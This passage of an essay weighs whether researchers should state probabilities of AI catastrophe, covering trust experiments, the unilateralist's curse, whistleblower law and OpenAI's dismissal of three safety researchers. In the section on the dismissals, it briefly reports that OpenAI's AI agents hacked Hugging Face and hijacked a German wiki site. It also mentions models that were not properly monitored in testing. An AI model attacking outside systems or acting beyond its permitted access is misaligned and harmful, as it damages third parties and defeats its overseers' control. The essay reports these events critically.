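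Stating a probability seems to reduce that harm. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who had people use forecasts and advice to decide whether to treat icy roads. People trusted the advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but they trusted and followed it more when it included the probability of freezing. Someone who hears that the chance of freezing is 30% knows that it usually won't freeze, so she has less reason to feel misled when it doesn't.

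### What openness does to trust

The experiments closest to the researcher's dilemma are about vaccines. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published a study in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine that were open about its drawbacks, open about its good features, or vague and reassuring. People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more appealing. Officials who choose vagueness to protect a vaccination campaign may therefore lose trust without getting more people vaccinated. If the vaccine is good, though, openness about its drawbacks can still lead to more deaths in the short run.

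Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than experts tend to expect. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC's news website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts such as the unemployment rate or the number of tigers in India. Giving a numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but barely reduced their trust in it or in its source. Saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust somewhat more. A researcher who says "between 2% and 10%" should therefore lose less trust than one who says "about 5%, but it could be higher or lower".

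Projections are a harder test because they can turn out to be wrong. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner reported five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some cases, and playing it down could raise support for policies based on the science. But when later projections contradicted the confident ones, the benefit shrank and trust could end up lower. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) had 328 people in Britain read an announcement that a vaccine was effective, with or without the uncertainty, and then read conflicting evidence. The confident announcement damaged trust more. Charlotte Dries and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When evidence changes* (2024).

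These findings qualify Hyde's transparency paradox. Bad news can reduce trust, but the experiments suggest that trust falls further when an expert hides doubts that later come out. Sounding certain may help an official who will leave her post next month, but it usually won't help a researcher who expects to be speaking about the same danger for twenty years.

### Dangers without precedent

Nobody has run such an experiment on people who later lived through a catastrophe, and it would be impossible to run one for human extinction. The participants judged information about vaccines, unemployment and tigers, which experts can measure, and most answered within minutes of reading it. An estimated 5% chance of extinction is one researcher's judgement, and people may be more likely to dismiss a researcher who admits how unsure she is than a statistics office that does the same.

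People also tend to misjudge very small probabilities. Demichelis and Ongaro explain that people usually understand a risk better as a count, such as 13 people in 1,000, but tend to give unlikely events too much weight until the probability falls below some threshold, and then no weight at all. Telling people that a disaster has one chance in 10,000 may therefore lead them to ignore it, while "a hundred times the usual risk" would get their attention but hide how small the risk still is. The researcher should give both figures, since either alone is likely to mislead. Her 5% estimate is probably well above the threshold, so people are more likely to be alarmed by it than to ignore it.

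The tornado studies apply least well to catastrophic risk. A family in Oklahoma may hear several warnings a year and learn within the hour whether each was right. A warning about extinction within thirty years can't be proved false until the thirty years are up, so anyone who calls it a false alarm sooner is guessing. But people will judge the researcher who gave it long before then, by her smaller predictions and by whether she changes her mind. If new safety methods lead her to lower her estimate from 10% to 3%, critics will probably say she was wrong before. The experiments on conflicting evidence suggest that she will lose less trust if she said from the start how unsure she was and what would change her mind.

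## Who should judge whether a statement is too harmful

If some statements are too harmful to make, someone has to judge which ones. That could be the researcher, her profession, her employer or the government. An epidemiologist who delays a warning for two days while hospitals prepare is probably right to wait, but she has decided for everyone else that they can do without the warning until then. A virologist who leaves the steps for assembling a pathogen out of her report makes a similar decision.

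### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same weakness in the world's defences against pandemics. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but none of them can be sure of that. Each makes an honest estimate and will publish if she thinks it would do more good than harm. Nine decide to keep quiet, but the tenth publishes, so everyone learns of the weakness.

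Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In their model, a disclosure has a true value, which is negative if it does net harm, and each person's estimate is that value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher then speaks only if her error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. Each of them has an 84% chance of rightly keeping quiet, but the chance that at least one of the ten speaks is

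1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. With only four people it is already about 50%.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the person with the most favourable estimate decides what happens. In the nineteenth century, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one grazier who thought a few would do little harm.

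The researchers could try to avoid the curse by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, and telling one another about the weakness may itself be the disclosure they disagree about. A researcher who can't consult anyone can still ask herself what she should believe if she were the most optimistic of the ten. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make her if disclosures are as likely to be good as bad. If two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate of the disclosure's value is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. In the example, that rule would cut the chance that one of four people wrongly speaks from about 50% to 9%.

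They could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards speaking, though a vote works much better. If their errors are independent and the ten publish only when at least six are in favour, they will publish wrongly about 0.2% of the time. But ten researchers who read the same papers and work for the same company may all make the same mistake, and then a vote is no better than one person's judgement.

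Deferring to the group would have stopped some people whom many now admire. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, though most people with clearance to read them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote, real or imagined, could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know what the papers said. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember lone acts that turned out well than ones that didn't.

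When a danger threatens everyone, it matters a great deal who gets to vote on whether a statement about it is too harmful. When most doctors still preferred to hide cancer diagnoses, a vote among doctors would have kept the diagnoses secret without giving patients a say.

### How well the model fits a forecast

The unilateralist's curse is most serious when one person acting alone can cause the harm, the act cannot be undone, and its effect is the same whoever does it. Publishing a pathogen's genetic sequence fits this description well. So did publishing the design of the hydrogen bomb, as *The Progressive* magazine did in 1979 after piecing it together.

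The model fits a probability estimate less well than a genetic sequence, particularly once others have given similar estimates. Amodei and Hinton had both given high probabilities of disaster before Hubinger gave his. If Hubinger had kept quiet, people would still have heard that AI might kill everyone, but they would have known less about how many people inside the companies believed it. The model also assumes that the value of an act doesn't depend on who does it, but it mattered that Hubinger led a safety team. And colleagues who think a forecast is wrong can rebut it, as LeCun did, which nobody can do to a genetic sequence.

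Some effects of a forecast are still irreversible. A rival who speeds up because of a warning may not slow down when the researcher revises her estimate. Someone who points out a danger that nobody else has considered is therefore much closer to the virologist's position, and has more reason to consult others before speaking.

The public can also get a distorted picture of a well-known danger when only some researchers speak about it. If only the most worried researchers give interviews, journalists will report the highest estimates in the field, even if every speaker is honest and careful. Asking the worried researchers to keep quiet would hide their views as well, so it would be better for their less worried colleagues to speak too.

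The model's result reverses when any one person can block an act. Suppose a researcher's report would do good, with a true value of +1, but she needs approval from ten people at her company, including lawyers and press officers. If each makes the same random errors as before and objects when he thinks the report would do harm, each has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks the report is then 82%. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as a real example.

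Both biases can operate at once. Independent academics can speak without permission, so the public will hear from whichever of them is most inclined to talk. People inside companies often know more but may need several approvals. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that people sometimes bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting. A manager who cites it to an employee should remember that his own veto has the opposite bias. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as affecting every kind of agent. A researcher who has already allowed for it doesn't need to do so again when her manager mentions it.

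### Whether researchers can predict the reaction

Judging whether a statement is too harmful requires predicting how people will respond to it, and scientific training is little help with that. A glaciologist probably knows no more than her neighbours about how a headline will affect a frightened reader. Officials and doctors have often predicted badly too, as when British psychiatrists expected bombing to cause millions of psychiatric casualties.

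People who communicate for a living may not do much better. In 2024 David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues reported that more than 1,500 people who work in politics did barely better than chance when predicting how persuasive 172 campaign messages would be. A year earlier, Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported that social scientists' forecasts of changes in areas such as political polarisation were, on average, no more accurate than those of simple statistical models. A press office making the decision would therefore also be relying on poor forecasts, and it might consider the company's share price as well.

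However, researchers can predict some effects of their statements well, particularly those that are close to their own work and will mostly appear soon. A virologist knows better than a press officer what a competent stranger could do with a particular detail, and an epidemiologist can find out how full the hospitals are. Researchers are much less able to predict whether an interview will start a race between companies or leave people hopeless in five years.

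Researchers' motives are a further reason to doubt their judgment, though it is hard to say which way those motives bias it. A researcher may stay silent to protect her salary, shares and friendships at work, or speak to gain attention, a book contract or revenge on a former boss. The losses from speaking are sometimes easier to measure than the gains. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Few people could expect to earn that much by issuing a warning. The company backed down after press coverage.

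A researcher who can't foresee the side effects of speaking still knows that it will tell people what she thinks, and she could base her decision on that. Evidence of a particular harm, like the infections the epidemiologist expects, is a much better reason to wait than a general fear of what the public might do.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employers can often decide the matter by threatening to fire people. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR to investigate. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI gave METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, access for six days. Tomek Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

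OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It had recent cause to worry about security because one of its engineers was under arrest, accused of bugging a room where executives met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, wrote that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

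The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives their account in more detail. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

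Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI's public statement did not say what the researchers had shared. Both could be partly true, since an employee may think a document is harmless even though the company's rules treat it as sensitive. The disappearing messages aren't conclusive evidence either, because people use them to leak secrets but also to avoid keeping old conversations on their phones.

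OpenAI did not say it had dismissed anyone for giving a probability of catastrophe, so the case is only indirectly relevant to a researcher who wants to give one. But it shows how much power an employer has over what its researchers can safely say. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach, chose the punishment and decided how much to explain. It has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because rivals and thieves would like to know how its models work, and its employees agreed to protect that information. That interest doesn't extend to employees' opinions of how dangerous the technology is, because they can usually state those opinions without revealing how the models work.

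A company also benefits when the public hears less about its failures. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but had said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. Warning executives privately may not help much. In an October letter to Sam Altman, twenty House Democrats wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers said the executives had replied that tests had to move fast to ship the models on time.

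The three researchers feared that what OpenAI said about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Their fear is reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid conversations the company would have allowed. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by saying which rule the three broke and what kind of information was involved. Constantin reported that the House Democrats asked for much of this information and gave the company until November 13 to answer.

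### What the law protects

Two years earlier, in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tried to limit this power with an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Until such a process existed, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

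California has since given some of these requests legal force through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, these employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they need not be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and usually pass reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

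The law's protection for whistleblowers is narrow. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it's unclear which employees qualify. This protection excludes contractors, who often test models. The danger must also be of a particular kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although an employee can also sue.

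Extinction is well above that threshold, but a researcher who thinks AI in general has a 5% chance of causing it may not have identified a specific danger from her employer's activities. SB 53 also doesn't protect her if she posts her estimate online. In Nolan's article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI explained that existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government or speak up inside the company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. He thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be legally protected. He has a point, since anyone can call themselves a safety group. The 2024 letter suggested a way round this by asking for an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and a legislature could approve such organisations by name.

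SB 53 may do more about misleading statements. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and any employee who reasonably believes that her company has done so can report it to the government. If an executive publicly plays down a danger that the company's tests have found, a researcher who knows about the tests can report the statement, although the public may never learn what she reported.

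No equivalent federal law protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of September.

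### When the government decides

A government can weigh dangers to the whole country, and it owns no shares in the company. It can also consult experts who already know the secret. These are often strong reasons to let a government judge whether technical details are too dangerous to publish, though secrecy can fail even when a court enforces it. In March 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information.

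Assessments are different because governments often have their own reasons for hiding them. The Pentagon Papers embarrassed officials largely by showing how little confidence their predecessors had felt about a war they were defending in public. The papers are therefore a closer parallel to a researcher's risk estimate than the bomb design is. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing them.

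A government's view of a danger can also change quickly. Early in September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and on September 29 he and the heads of AI companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced models. A researcher who needed official permission to state her estimate might have got different answers early and late that month, even with no change in the evidence.

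### Spreading the judgement

A researcher can share the decision with other people instead of making it alone or obeying her employer. Several procedures allow this, but each involves concealing something.

Anonymous surveys protect researchers and also address the curse directly, because they report the middle of the range of views as well as its extremes. But readers can't ask the respondents for their reasons, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. A survey of a whole field can also obscure the views of the few people who have seen an unreleased model.

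A well-designed survey could test Coxon's charge that senior people soften their views in public by asking employees at the main companies for their own estimate of the risk and the figure they would give a reporter. If the two figures usually matched, the charge would look much weaker. If they didn't, the public would learn how much to discount what it hears, and nobody would have to accuse a colleague by name.

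Confidential disclosure to officials works better for dangerous details. A virologist can explain a weakness in full to people who can fix it, without telling anyone who might exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government confidentially before announcing their cryptographic findings. But the public sees only what officials choose to release and can't tell whether they acted. LawAI warns that under SB 53 the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. A researcher could report a grave danger to the right office and find that it has no power to act, which would give her more reason to tell the public.

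Professional codes let researchers settle some of these questions before a dispute arises. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, members must report signs of risk that might result in harm, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". If a manager asks a researcher to keep quiet, citing the duty to report is easier than defending a personal objection. But the association can't bar anyone from working in AI, unlike a medical board, which can stop a doctor from practising. A code can also present a prejudice shared by the profession as a principle.

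Biologists have done more than write a code. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for such information and seek outside advice on them. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming. Paul Berg and his colleagues published the worries behind the pause in *Science* in July 1974, while they were still unsure whether the danger was real.
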